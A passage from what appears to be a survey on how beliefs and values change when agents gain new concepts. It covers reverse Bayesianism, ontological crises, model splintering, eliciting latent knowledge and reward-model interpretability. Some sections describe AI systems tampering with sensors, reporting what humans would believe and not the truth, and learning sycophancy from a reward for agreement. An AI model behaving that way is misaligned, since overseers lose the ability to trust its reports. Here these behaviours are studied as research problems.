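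A defender of the rule can reply that you already knew about the owner's tastes and should have reached this conclusion earlier. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the new distinction supplied a link your reasoning had lacked. Another defence splits the change into two steps, so that awareness first grows according to the rule and the probabilities change afterwards. But no new evidence arrives between the steps, so Steele and Stefánsson see nothing to justify the second.

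Pettigrew's own objection doesn't depend on evidence. Suppose you know so little about politics that you give each of Jan's three possibilities a probability of a third. When you learn that there are two kinds of liberal, you may want to give each of the four possibilities a quarter, as you would have if you had known about them from the start. "Liberal" then becomes twice as probable as "conservative", which breaks the rule. Pettigrew points out that political manoeuvring partly determines what counts as a main category in politics, which weakens the reply that the two kinds of liberal are only subcategories.

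This objection is weaker than the surprise party example. If people always divided their probabilities equally, anyone could make pollution seem a more likely cause of a fish kill just by listing more kinds of pollutant. But Pettigrew only needs to claim that dividing them equally is sometimes reasonable, and it may be for someone who knows nothing about the subject.

### The other tenant and the other tails

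*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) presents two cases that together raise further problems for the rule. In the first, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You assign a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to the singer being Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, you also assign 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

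"The singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" had the same probability, so reverse Bayesianism requires them to stay equal. But the second now covers both Bob and the other tenant, so the other tenant must get a probability of 0. Applying the rule only to pairs that can't both be true gives the same result. The landlord and "a tenant" were equally probable and one of them must be singing, so both stay at 0.5. The landlord and Bob were also equally probable, so Bob stays at 0.5 too, which leaves 0 for the other tenant. The natural solution is to keep the landlord and Bob equally probable and let the probability of "a tenant" rise.

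In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give 0.5 to heads, 0.5 to tails and 0.5 to the lion. Then you become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Here it would be a mistake to keep heads and the lion equal, because tails would then become more likely than heads. Heads should stay at 0.5, and Stonehenge should take its probability from the lion. If we give the new possibility 0.2 in both cases, sensible figures might be:

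| | Landlord or heads | Bob or lion | Other tenant or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cases, before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered |
| Singer, after | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Coin, after | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The two cases begin with the same probabilities and the same logical relations, so no rule that uses only these can give the right answer in both.

On Mahtani's explanation, you already had an attitude towards the other tenant before you thought of one. Another tenant will only mildly surprise you if this is your first visit and the place looks like shared accommodation, but will astonish you if Bob and his landlord are close friends who tell you everything. If someone had offered you a bet on another tenant, you would also have bet differently in these two cases. One way of developing this idea is to say that you had a probability for the other tenant all along. Ordinary conditionalisation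 can then explain the change if a piece of evidence, such as the tone of the singing, brought the possibility to mind.

This is plausible for tenants and coins, because you already have the concepts of a tenant and an engraving. Mahtani doesn't try to extend it to radically new concepts. A regulator who has never come across anything like the seventh number in the river's AI monitoring system presumably has no hidden opinion about it.

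### Two ways to repair the rule

In an early draft, Steele and Stefánsson restricted the rule to pairs of old propositions where the new possibility favours neither. A pair qualifies if, for instance, both propositions are inconsistent with the new possibility. This restriction works for the landlord and Bob. But heads and the lion are both inconsistent with Stonehenge, so the restricted rule keeps them equally probable and can give a fair coin a 60% chance of landing tails.

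Steele and Stefánsson therefore add a second condition in their book. Each of the two propositions must keep its old probability, assuming one of the old possibilities is true. In the table, the probability of Bob, assuming the singer is Bob or the landlord, is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, as before. The probability of the lion, assuming heads or the lion, is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so the condition fails and the rule no longer applies. However, you can check the condition only if you already know the new probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that their conditions logically imply the conclusion, so the principle describes when the ratios stay the same but can't be used to work out what to believe. They doubt that any general rule exists, because a new possibility can change how old propositions bear on each other, with no clear boundary between the beliefs it affects and those it doesn't.

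Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, is more hopeful. On his account, the agent first revises its stock of propositions and settles which old ones correspond to which new ones, then extends its probabilities. A version of reverse Bayesianism that takes these correspondences into account can handle cases like Mahtani's. Roussos leaves the choice of correspondences to the agent, but recommends preserving any earlier reasoning that the discovery has not disturbed. In the coin case, you would presumably keep "heads" and "tails", because you got your probabilities by thinking about a coin with two sides. In the singer case, you would keep "landlord" and "Bob", because you got them by thinking about who was in the flat.

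This seems to identify the difference between the two cases correctly. It also means that an agent needs a record of why it has its probabilities, which a list of probabilities doesn't contain.

### Something I have not thought of

A different solution is to set some probability aside in advance. Suppose you had given Jan's three possibilities 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16, and the remaining 0.2 to "something else". When you acquire the concept of a leftist, you might give it 0.15 and leave 0.05 for whatever you still haven't thought of, without having to change the three old figures. The philosopher Abner Shimony introduced the name "catch-all" for a proposition like "something else" in 1970.

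de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that with catch-alls, all awareness growth is refinement. Her example is someone who has received a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems, never having heard of short stories. For this person, "short stories" splits off from "neither a novel nor poems". De Canson adds that nobody has to invent the catch-all specially. Standard Bayesian theory requires anyone who entertains a proposition to entertain its negation as well, and the negation of "a novel or poems" is the catch-all. In her view, a person whose awareness grows becomes able to tell apart possibilities that they had previously lumped together.

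De Canson argues that we can know a lot about how likely a proposition is without knowing what it contains. This answers the usual objection, that we can't give such a proposition a sensible probability. If someone who loves experimental writing gives you a book, it probably isn't anything as ordinary as a novel. Physicists who know how many theories their predecessors abandoned have good reason to expect a theory that no one has yet proposed. Conversely, you may understand "novel" and "poems" perfectly well and have no idea which the book is more likely to contain.

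Some economists base the probability of the catch-all on how often the agent has missed something before. For example, if the regulator has traced 50 fish kills and five had a cause that was not on its list, 0.1 would be a reasonable probability for "something else" next time. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that we should be especially ready to find we have missed something in novel or complicated situations, such as using a new technology on the climate.

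They still doubt that a catch-all is well defined. "None of the above" means all possibilities except the known ones, and someone with limited awareness can't survey all possibilities. They concede that people may entertain such propositions, but they don't think rationality requires it. Romanovskiy also finds no general requirement to entertain them.

The size of the reserve is a more practical problem. Suppose nineteenth-century physicists had set aside a probability of 0.05 for theories they hadn't thought of. When special relativity appeared, refinement alone could have given it no more than 0.05, even if it explained the known observations much better than its rivals. Conditionalisation couldn't have raised that until someone made a new observation. Romanovskiy prefers a proposal by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn that leaves the catch-all's probability indefinite. This removes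 the 0.05 limit but again doesn't determine how much probability a new theory should get.

A catch-all also doesn't help someone who was certain that there was nothing else. In Mahtani's second case, you were sure that the tails side shows a lion, so you gave "tails without a lion" a probability of 0, which leaves no probability to give to Stonehenge. De Canson discusses a related case, in which someone takes "a novel or poems" to cover every possibility. She treats this as part of an older problem for Bayesians, whose theory requires people to recognise every necessary truth. She may be right, but people often discover new concepts when they were sure that their list was complete.

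### Why the usual arguments disagree

Philosophers have several arguments for conditionalisation. Pettigrew takes six of them and asks what each supports when awareness grows and no evidence arrives. They come in three pairs, each with a practical version about the results of your choices and a version about the accuracy of your beliefs:

| Argument for conditionalisation | What it supports when awareness grows |
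|---|---|
| A plan to conditionalise has the highest expected value | Nothing |
| Any other plan will leave you worse off than you could have been, whatever happens | Your old probabilities must be an average of the ones you might adopt |
| Once the evidence is in, conditionalising has the highest expected value | In a refinement, keep the old probabilities; in an expansion, nothing |

The first pair fails because, to calculate a plan's expected value, you would need to know which new concept you would meet in each possible state of the world. You can't list the concepts you might acquire, because you would need to have them already to list them.

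The second pair of arguments does produce a rule, but a very weak one. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the left or on the right. You plan to lower the probability of "left" to 5/12 if you discover two kinds of left-winger, and to lower "right" to 5/12 if you discover two kinds of right-winger. There is no good reason for this plan, but the rule allows it because the two sets of probabilities average a half each. The third pair produces a rule that is too strong in a refinement. If you began with a third for each of Jan's possibilities, it forbids you to move to a quarter each.

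Pettigrew concludes that these arguments bind you only while you still judge things by your old probabilities. A new concept can make you set those probabilities aside, as can first encountering the idea that the world might be an illusion. Usually this affects only related beliefs, so learning the concept of a leftist may make you rethink Jan's politics, but not how many white rhinos are left in the wild. He suggests that people tend to set beliefs aside when they realise they would have reached different ones if they had known about the new possibility from the start. He is describing what people do, and thinks that no norm determines when they should do it.

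Pettigrew discusses a drawback of this view. Suppose you put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.4 and later, with no new evidence, at 0.6. If we measure inaccuracy by squared error, your total error is 0.52 whether or not it rains. Had you said 0.5 both times, it would have been 0.50. Pettigrew replies that by the time you reconsider, you can no longer change your first estimate, so this comparison doesn't show that you should stick to it. That's a fair reply about what to do now, but it leaves him little basis for criticizing someone who uses every new distinction as an excuse to drop an unwelcome belief.

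### Agents with different state spaces

In a group, one member may have to reason about another who lacks a concept. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) developed a model for this, because earlier work had shown that standard models allow only trivial forms of unawareness. To see why, suppose the farmer is unaware of sewage spills. He should then also be unaware of his own unawareness, so he shouldn't know that the statement "the farmer doesn't know that he is unaware of spills" is true. But the statement is true in every state, because nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular thing. In a standard model, everyone knows whatever is true in every state, so the farmer does know that the statement is true, which is a contradiction.

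Heifetz and colleagues replace the single state space with several, some more detailed than others. A projection takes each state in a richer space to a state in a poorer one by dropping detail. At each state, an agent considers possible only states from one space, which can't be richer than the state's own. The agent is aware of an event if the space those states come from has enough detail to express it. "There will be a spill or there won't" is true at every state detailed enough to express it, but the farmer doesn't know it, because the states he considers leave out spills.

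Suppose the angler wants to sell the farmer a fishing lease for next year. (In economics, the usual version of this example is about the sale of a company.) The lease is worth £1,000 in a normal year. A sewage spill would reduce its value by £400, and a summer release of water from the dam would increase it by £400. The angler has thought about spills but not releases, and the farmer has thought about releases but not spills. We need four spaces:

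| Space | States | Average value of the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Spill and release, spill only, release only, neither | £1,000 |
| Spills | Spill, no spill | £800 |
| Releases | Release, no release | £1,200 |
| Blank | One state, with no mention of either | £1,000 |

In this example, the four full states are equally likely, and each state in a poorer space has the total probability of the full states that project to it. The angler and the farmer have a common prior in the sense that their probabilities come from the same distribution over the full states. But the angler thinks the lease is worth £800 and the farmer thinks £1,200, so if they trade at £1,000, each expects to gain £200.

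The angler's beliefs about the farmer depend on the farmer's position in the spills space. The farmer can't be thinking about releases there, because that space doesn't contain any, and he is unaware of spills. That leaves the blank space, so the angler believes that the farmer values the lease at exactly £1,000. The farmer believes the same about the angler. Each expects to profit from someone who has nothing to gain or lose, and neither suspects that he is missing anything.

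### What happens to agreement

Aumann's theorem doesn't rule out this trade, because it applies only to probabilities that are common knowledge, and neither the angler nor the farmer knows the other's valuation. A version of the theorem still holds in these structures, because two people's probabilities can be common knowledge only if both people can express them, and Aumann's proof then works within the concepts they share. But a common prior rules out less here than it does in a standard model. The angler and the farmer both expect to profit in every state, which couldn't happen in a standard model with a common prior, because their expected gains from the trade would have to cancel out on average.

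In Aumann's coin example, two people reached agreement by exchanging figures. But if the angler tells the farmer that she values the lease at £800, a figure his own model rules out, he can tell that something is wrong with the model but not what.

However, a sentence that carries no information can change the farmer's mind. Schipper (2026), in *Awareness and AGM Belief Revision*, gives the example "You suffer from cuppacupitis or you do not suffer from cuppacupitis". The sentence is true whatever your state of health, but it makes you aware of an invented disease. If someone tells the farmer that there will either be a sewage spill next year or there won't, he learns nothing about the river, but he starts to consider spills. If he gives them the probability in the common prior, his valuation falls from £1,200 to £1,000 and he no longer expects to profit from the trade.

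Schipper also states a version of reverse Bayesianism without numbers. After a remark like this, the states you consider possible should be the more detailed versions of those you considered possible before. The farmer would split each of his states into one with a spill and one without, and rule nothing out. Schipper argues that this is right for knowledge, which is never false, but not always for belief. Someone who has heard of no illness except the common cold may be sure that a cold is causing their symptoms, then reasonably become less sure on hearing of another illness. According to Schipper, reverse Bayesianism assumes that people stay fully committed to their old beliefs even after learning that the state space behind them was incomplete. This is close to Pettigrew's point about stepping back from one's old probabilities.

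The farmer could easily find a probability for spills only because the common prior already contained one. The modeller had put it there, and had also specified a full space covering everything either party might come to think about. The parties don't need to share any concepts at the start, but the concepts of both must be simplifications of that full space. To represent the regulator as unaware of the AI monitoring system's seventh number, a modeller would need a space whose states describe both the river's oxygen and the number, a projection that drops the number, and a probability for each combination. The modeller could estimate those probabilities from past readings, and the regulator could learn to predict the number from the oxygen without finding out what the number measures.

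## What happens to values when concepts change

Someone who learns that there are two kinds of liberal has to decide how probable each kind is. If they wanted a liberal to win an election, they also have to decide how much they want each kind to win. Suppose a regulator scores a river 1 if it is clean and 0 if it is polluted, then replaces this two-state model with one that tracks forty chemicals. The new model has no "clean" or "polluted" state, so the old scores don't apply to any of its states.

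In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent changes its model of the world and its goal may no longer be defined in the new one. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms. The goal could instead be defined by the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and because an agent can improve its readings by tampering with the source of the signal.

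### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc's solution was to translate the new states into old ones. If U gives the utility of each old state, and φ turns each new state s into an old one, then s has utility U(φ(s)). If s resembles several old states, φ gives each a probability, and the utility of s is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

To find φ, de Blanc used only what the agent can do and see. In each model, an action moves the world from one hidden state to another, and each state produces an observation. He looked for φ together with a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, so that each model could simulate the other. The agent should be able to translate a new state into an old one, work out the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. If T_old and T_new are the tables of probabilities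 for moving between states, this means that

ψ · T_old · φ ≈ T_new

for every action. The two models should also predict similar observations. A search program adjusts both maps to make the total error as small as it can.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map was approximately:

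| New square | Translated into old square |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new right end gets a utility of 1 and the other squares get 0, as most people would expect. But the simulation is inaccurate in the middle. An agent that moves right from the third of five squares will certainly reach the fourth. If we translate its position into the old model, move it there and translate back, we get a 36% chance of the fourth square and a 50% chance of the right end.

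The result also looks less natural with a different goal. Suppose the agent wanted to be on the third of the four squares. The map gives the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the new third square about 0.5. The old third square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but in the longer corridor these are different squares. If the agent wanted to be there because a lamp hangs two steps from the left end, it should now go to the third square, but the map sends it to the fourth. The calculation of φ never uses the agent's goal or its reasons for having it.

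For the same reason, the method can't distinguish between new states that behave alike. If the angler's new model divides trout into wild and farmed, and the two look the same and respond to the same actions, both get the old utility of "trout", even if the angler would much rather have wild ones. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The search also settled on different maps from different starting points, and he reported the best of ten runs.

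### Valuing things that may not exist

De Blanc could write down both models and the goal, but an AI system helping a person can't, because it has no direct access to the person's model. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that people mostly value latent variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the raw light reaching their eyes. People valued such things long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They also want these things to be real, as when a parent wants their child to be happy and not just to look happy.

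Suppose an AI system shows the angler photographs of possible rivers, asks which he prefers, and learns from his answers. He ranks a river low if he sees dead fish in the photograph, but he can't react to dead fish he doesn't see, so the system may learn to prefer rivers whose dead fish don't get photographed. He could rank the system's actions instead, but he can't predict all their effects, and some actions may not fit his model. Wentworth points out that premodern people might have had no place in their models for genetic engineering. Watching what the angler does won't reveal everything he values either, since he may care about people whose lives he will never affect.

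The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "corresponds" means. Some variables correspond to nothing, as in Wentworth's example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI system that uses this person's model will make bad predictions, but if it uses a better one, part of what the person values is no longer defined. Concepts like "tree" are easier to match, because trees share a pattern that any good learner could use to make predictions. A concept that is a natural latent can be recovered from any model that explains the same observations.

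The system can reasonably ignore the ghosts if they matter only to a few of the person's habits. But suppose the person's ideas of honesty and family duty all rest on pleasing their ancestors' ghosts. If they learned that the ghosts don't exist, they would eventually find something else to believe, but they might not trust their first reaction and would want time or help to work out a better one.

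Abram Demski replied to Wentworth that nobody should impose a general method of translation from outside. People often discover that something they value isn't part of the world, and they have views about good and bad ways of dealing with that. An AI system should learn which ways people would endorse on reflection. This respects people's opinions more than de Blanc's map, which ignores them. But what a person would endorse on reflection is itself a latent variable that the system can't observe, so the system has to solve at least one pointers problem before it can use this approach to solve the others.

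### When one goal becomes several

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when concepts that work in one model fail in another. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he placed changes of model on a continuum, from slightly unfamiliar surroundings to a completely new ontology.

Suppose the regulator trains an AI system on 40 rivers labelled "healthy" or "unhealthy", and clear water and trout go together in all of them. The system could take "healthy" to mean clear or to mean full of trout, and either fits every label. If it is then given a clear river with no trout, the two meanings lead to different labels. In Armstrong's terms, a goal splinters when a more detailed model allows several natural ways to extend it and they disagree about cases that could really occur. It also splinters if there is no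 natural way to extend it. If clear water and trout always went together, the system could track both without the goal splintering.

The extensions have to be natural because someone can always invent another, such as "clear, except for the river Severn", and if these counted, every goal would splinter whenever anything new turned up. Armstrong requires natural extensions to be simple, but doesn't settle how to measure simplicity. Different extensions could be simple for a system with different basic features, and it might not detect a splintering that is obvious to a person.

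With his approach, a system can at least detect when to be careful. If the extensions disagree, it can ask people what they meant, or choose a plan that does reasonably well on all of them. Suppose one plan would produce ten clear rivers, two of them with trout, and another would produce six clear rivers, five of them with trout. A system that counts clear rivers chooses the first. One that compares the plans' worst scores, two and five, chooses the second. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests first consulting people's preferences about how to extend their own values, such as consistency, simplicity or analogy with other values, and then using a conservative mix if several extensions remain.

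### Whether people resolve these crises well

If people had a good method for adapting their values when their concepts change, an AI system could copy it. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI safety, has asked whether they do. He imagines a robot that collects loose change in its owner's house and represents the world as everyday objects. A prankster replaces its model with one based on particle physics. The robot crashes because its goal requires a list of objects, which the new model doesn't supply.

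People who study physics continue to function. Dai thinks this is because they keep their everyday model of themselves, other people and ordinary objects, and use physics only to correct particular predictions. If so, they have avoided an ontological crisis rather than resolved it. The reference entry *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai considers this a mild crisis at most, because a world of gods, people and matter is quite similar to a world of people and matter. A harder case would arise if people could copy their minds. Someone who believes in equal votes would have to decide whether a person with a million copies has one vote or a million.

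Existing disputes don't suggest that people share a method for translating their values into new concepts. When people learn that they are physical systems, some deny it, some redefine free will to fit, and others conclude that they have no free will. Dai also takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation exists, which would give people good grounds for nihilism.

One reply is that people's values already apply to the physical world. Some process leads from the arrangement of particles around a person to that person's everyday picture of things, and the person's values apply to the picture. Every arrangement of particles therefore gets a value through the picture it produces. But the picture can be wrong. If someone replaces the angler's trout with convincing models, the angler's picture still contains trout, so the arrangement still gets a high value. The reply works only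 if we can distinguish what the picture is about from other things that would produce the same picture.

### Keeping old values or changing them

De Blanc and Armstrong look for ways to carry old values into new models. This appeals to people who build AI systems, who would like a system's goals to survive whatever it learns. It also seems right in some human cases. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept Alignment* that young children who watch someone pour the same amount of liquid into a tall glass and a wide one believe the tall glass contains more. Such a child may disagree with an adult about how to share juice fairly. Once the child understands volume, it will choose different glasses, but it may still want equal shares, as it did before.

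Other changes are harder to describe in this way. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents a person's ontology as a function that gives the strength of each feature in a course of events, and the person's values as a weight for each feature. Suppose the angler gives trout a weight of 2 and clear water a weight of 1. A year with trout at strength 5 and clarity at 4 is worth 14 to him (2 × 5 + 1 × 4). He then learns to recognise different river insects, whose variety that year has a strength of 3. If he cares about insects only as food for trout, their weight is 0 and the year is still worth 14. If he comes to enjoy them for their own sake and gives them a weight of 1, it is worth 17. His old weights don't determine which weight he should give the insects, just as a person's old probabilities don't determine how much probability to give a possibility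 they have just become aware of.

It would be strange to tell the angler that coming to care about insects was a mistake. People who learn to appreciate music or understand another culture often think they now value things they should have valued all along. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed statement of values will eventually stop fitting the world, because AI systems change what words like "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean in practice. For example, when millions of people write with AI, the difference between human and machine authorship becomes a new ethical question. A defender of fixed values could reply that honesty is the same value as before and only the facts have changed. That reply seems plausible for authorship and for the juice, but not for the angler's concern for insects.

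Letting new concepts change values is dangerous because someone else may choose the concepts. An AI system meant to satisfy the angler could teach him to value whatever is easiest to provide. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats both manipulation and "preference lock-in" as failures, and proposes that a system should try to improve a person's well-being within limits on how far it may shift their preferences and beliefs. Such limits are a sensible precaution, but the size of a shift is a poor guide to whether it is an improvement. For example, learning about volume could change a child's choices more than a clever advertisement would.

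### The diamond in the vault

An AI system that shares a person's values still has to tell the person what is happening, and it may know this only in its own concepts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem by describing an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The system must in some sense know about the tampering, since it correctly predicts the resulting video.

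The obvious solution is to train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can provide correct answers for simple cases, and the reporter might then answer difficult ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* works out which of the predictor's variables correspond to the human concept. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

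Both reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, give the right answer whenever people can tell what happened. If people label 1,000 simple cases correctly, both score 1,000. If people mislabel five, the human simulator copies the mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 995. Training may therefore favour the human simulator, and nobody will notice until a thief does something people can't detect.

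Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to make training prefer the direct translator:

- Penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so it may be more complicated. But if the predictor thinks in terms of atoms, translating "diamond" may be more complicated still.
- Penalise reporters that take a lot of computation. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, but this may not save enough if the predictor is huge and human reasoning is easy to imitate.
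- Penalise reporters that wait for the predictor to finish the video. The human simulator needs to know what people will see. But suppose a thief first fixes the camera permanently and steals the diamond an hour later. A bad reporter can tell as soon as the camera is fixed that people will believe the diamond is safe, before the predictor has worked out whether the thief will take it.

None of these counterexamples shows that real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could imagine a plausible failure. ARC describes the core difficulty, called *ontology identification*, as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's. They worry less about neat differences, such as atoms versus solid objects, than about messy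 ones, where parts of the AI system's reasoning don't correspond to anything people would recognise as a concept. The river monitor's seventh number may be one such part.

### Whether finding concepts requires knowing values

Some researchers argue that a complete solution to ontology identification would have to contain knowledge of human values. Suppose a method takes examples that people can label and produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case people couldn't have labelled. We can add this case to the examples and run the method again. If the method works every time, the set of cases it can handle keeps growing and could eventually include every case.

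Some of those cases will be very strange. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog looks healthy but will starve, because its body can't use ordinary food. If the robot does the same to the diamond, nobody will mind. The reporter has to treat the two cases differently to extend "healthy dog" and "the diamond" correctly, seemingly because people want different things from dogs and diamonds. But the examples contained only factual questions, so it is unclear how the reporter could have learned this.

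Goals do affect which concepts suit someone, as they did for the farmer and the angler. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a cyclist who can ignore how the bicycle works until a tyre goes flat.

Critics reply that the reporter doesn't need to handle every case. It could answer "unclear" about the mirror-image dog and still detect an ordinary theft. The other side answers that knowing when to say "unclear" also requires values, since the reporter must recognise that mirroring a dog matters but moving it across the room doesn't. That's true of dogs, but a cautious reporter could refuse to answer about anything mirrored, including diamonds, and lose little. The argument is also informal, and its proponents were looking for an impossibility proof but hadn't found one. A perfect reporter seems unlikely without values, but a limited one could still protect the diamond.

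### Inferring what someone wants when they lack a concept

A person's concepts also affect what an observer can learn from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person understands the situation as well as the observer does. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane without knowing what one is. An observer who assumes the pedestrian does know may conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

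The standard method looks for the rewards R that best explain a path ζ, using Bayes' rule to calculate P(R | ζ). Rane and colleagues add the person's *construal*, a simplified model of how actions lead to results, written T̃. They calculate

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃),

which considers every combination of rewards and construals.

In their example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she may not realise that she can walk through it. Suppose we watch her in three towns. In two, the bakery is behind such a building and she goes to the restaurant. In the third, both places are on the street and she goes to the bakery. Assume that she picks the place she prefers 95% of the time if she thinks she can reach both, and otherwise goes to the only one she thinks she can reach. The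 probability of her three choices is then:

| | Prefers the bakery | Prefers the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about unlocked buildings | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| Doesn't know | 0.95 | 0.05 |

An observer who assumes that she knows uses only the first row and gives a 5% probability that she prefers the bakery. If the observer instead starts with all four combinations equally likely, the probability is 91%. The third town accounts for the difference because it shows what she does when the buildings don't matter.

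Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse an observer can do by ignoring construals. It is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the limit 110 times larger, so mistakes can be much bigger when plans are long-term. To test whether such mistakes actually happen, they ran simulations on small grids, where coloured goals stood for the bakery and the restaurant, and pale squares ("notches") stood for the unlocked buildings. When the demonstrator ignored notches and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three grids, the standard method inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one.

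They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each demonstrator preferred:

| Demonstrator | Participants who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Uses notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Uses notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Ignores notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Ignores notches, prefers pink | 70% |

The last row is the difficult case, and most people still got it right. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's. But these correlations come from only four scenarios, and the instructions told participants that notches were hard to see and that some goals might therefore seem inaccessible. The experiment shows that people can take someone's concepts into account when reminded to, but not how often they do so unprompted.

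The joint method also had an easy task in one respect, because Rane and colleagues gave it the concept of a notch and it only had to decide whether the demonstrator shared it. They acknowledge that real situations contain countless more features. An observer who lacks the concept behind someone's behaviour can still make the same kind of mistake as the robot that had no feature for distance to objects.

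### Concepts in models of human preferences

Language-model developers face a version of this problem when they train reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers and then score new ones. A reward model may predict those choices well without using the concepts people had in mind. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) trains the model to score each answer on concepts such as helpfulness and correctness, then predict the overall preference from those scores. Labelling every answer for every concept would be expensive, so the system selects the labels likely to be most informative. It learned the concepts from fewer labels than simpler methods needed and predicted preferences at least as accurately.

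*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) describes this kind of learning in Bayesian terms. The learner starts with many possible ways of turning inputs into concepts and uses people's labels as evidence about which is right. Both approaches need people to name the concepts beforehand, so neither can discover a concept that people care about but haven't named.

Researchers can also examine reward models trained without such a list. *reward-lens* (2026) compares two of them, Skywork and ArmoRM. For each of six concepts, including agreement, hedging and helpfulness, it finds a direction in each model's internal representation and scores how closely that direction matches the one that raises the reward, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In Skywork, agreement scored 0.34, and pushing the representation further in the agreement direction steadily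 raised the reward. In ArmoRM, no concept scored above 0.08, and pushing the representation had only about 1% as much effect.

So two models built to predict what people prefer can differ greatly in how they relate to the same human concepts. ArmoRM may combine the six concepts in a way no single direction captures, or it may rely on concepts the researchers didn't test. Skywork's result is easier to interpret but not necessarily more reassuring, since training a language model with a reward for agreement may lead it to tell people what they want to hear.

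## Building one ontology for several stakeholders, or keeping several

The agents that disagreed about a lion adapted in pairs, and most ended up with different ontologies. Some groups need one set of definitions for everyone, such as hospitals that share a database or the users of a public land register. Such a group can vote on what the common ontology should contain, or discuss it until enough people agree. It can also keep several ontologies and record who holds which. (Category theory offers another way to merge models, once someone has specified how they overlap.)

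### Voting on statements

In *Ontology merging as social choice*, Porello and Endriss (2014) treat merging as a kind of election. The parties start with an agenda, a finite list of statements that an ontology might contain. Some are about concepts, such as "every wetland is farmland", and others are about particular things, such as "this site is wetland". Each party submits a consistent set of statements from the agenda, and an aggregator combines these sets into one collective ontology. For example, the majority rule accepts every statement that more than half of the parties submitted, and the union rule accepts every statement that anyone submitted.

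Porello and Endriss make an open-world assumption, under which a party can leave out a statement without rejecting it. Committees that vote on yes-or-no questions usually treat a missing yes as a no. Suppose the regulator's ontology classes water with more than 50 milligrams of nitrate per litre as polluted, and the farmer's and the angler's don't mention nitrate. Under the majority rule, the regulator's statement fails with one supporter out of three, although nobody disputes it. The difference between omitting and rejecting a statement matters because an agenda may be very long and each party may know only part of the subject.

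Now suppose the farmer, the angler and the regulator have to classify a wet meadow beside the river:

| | Every wetland is farmland | This site is wetland | This site is not farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Yes | Yes | – |
| Angler | Yes | – | Yes |
| Regulator | – | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

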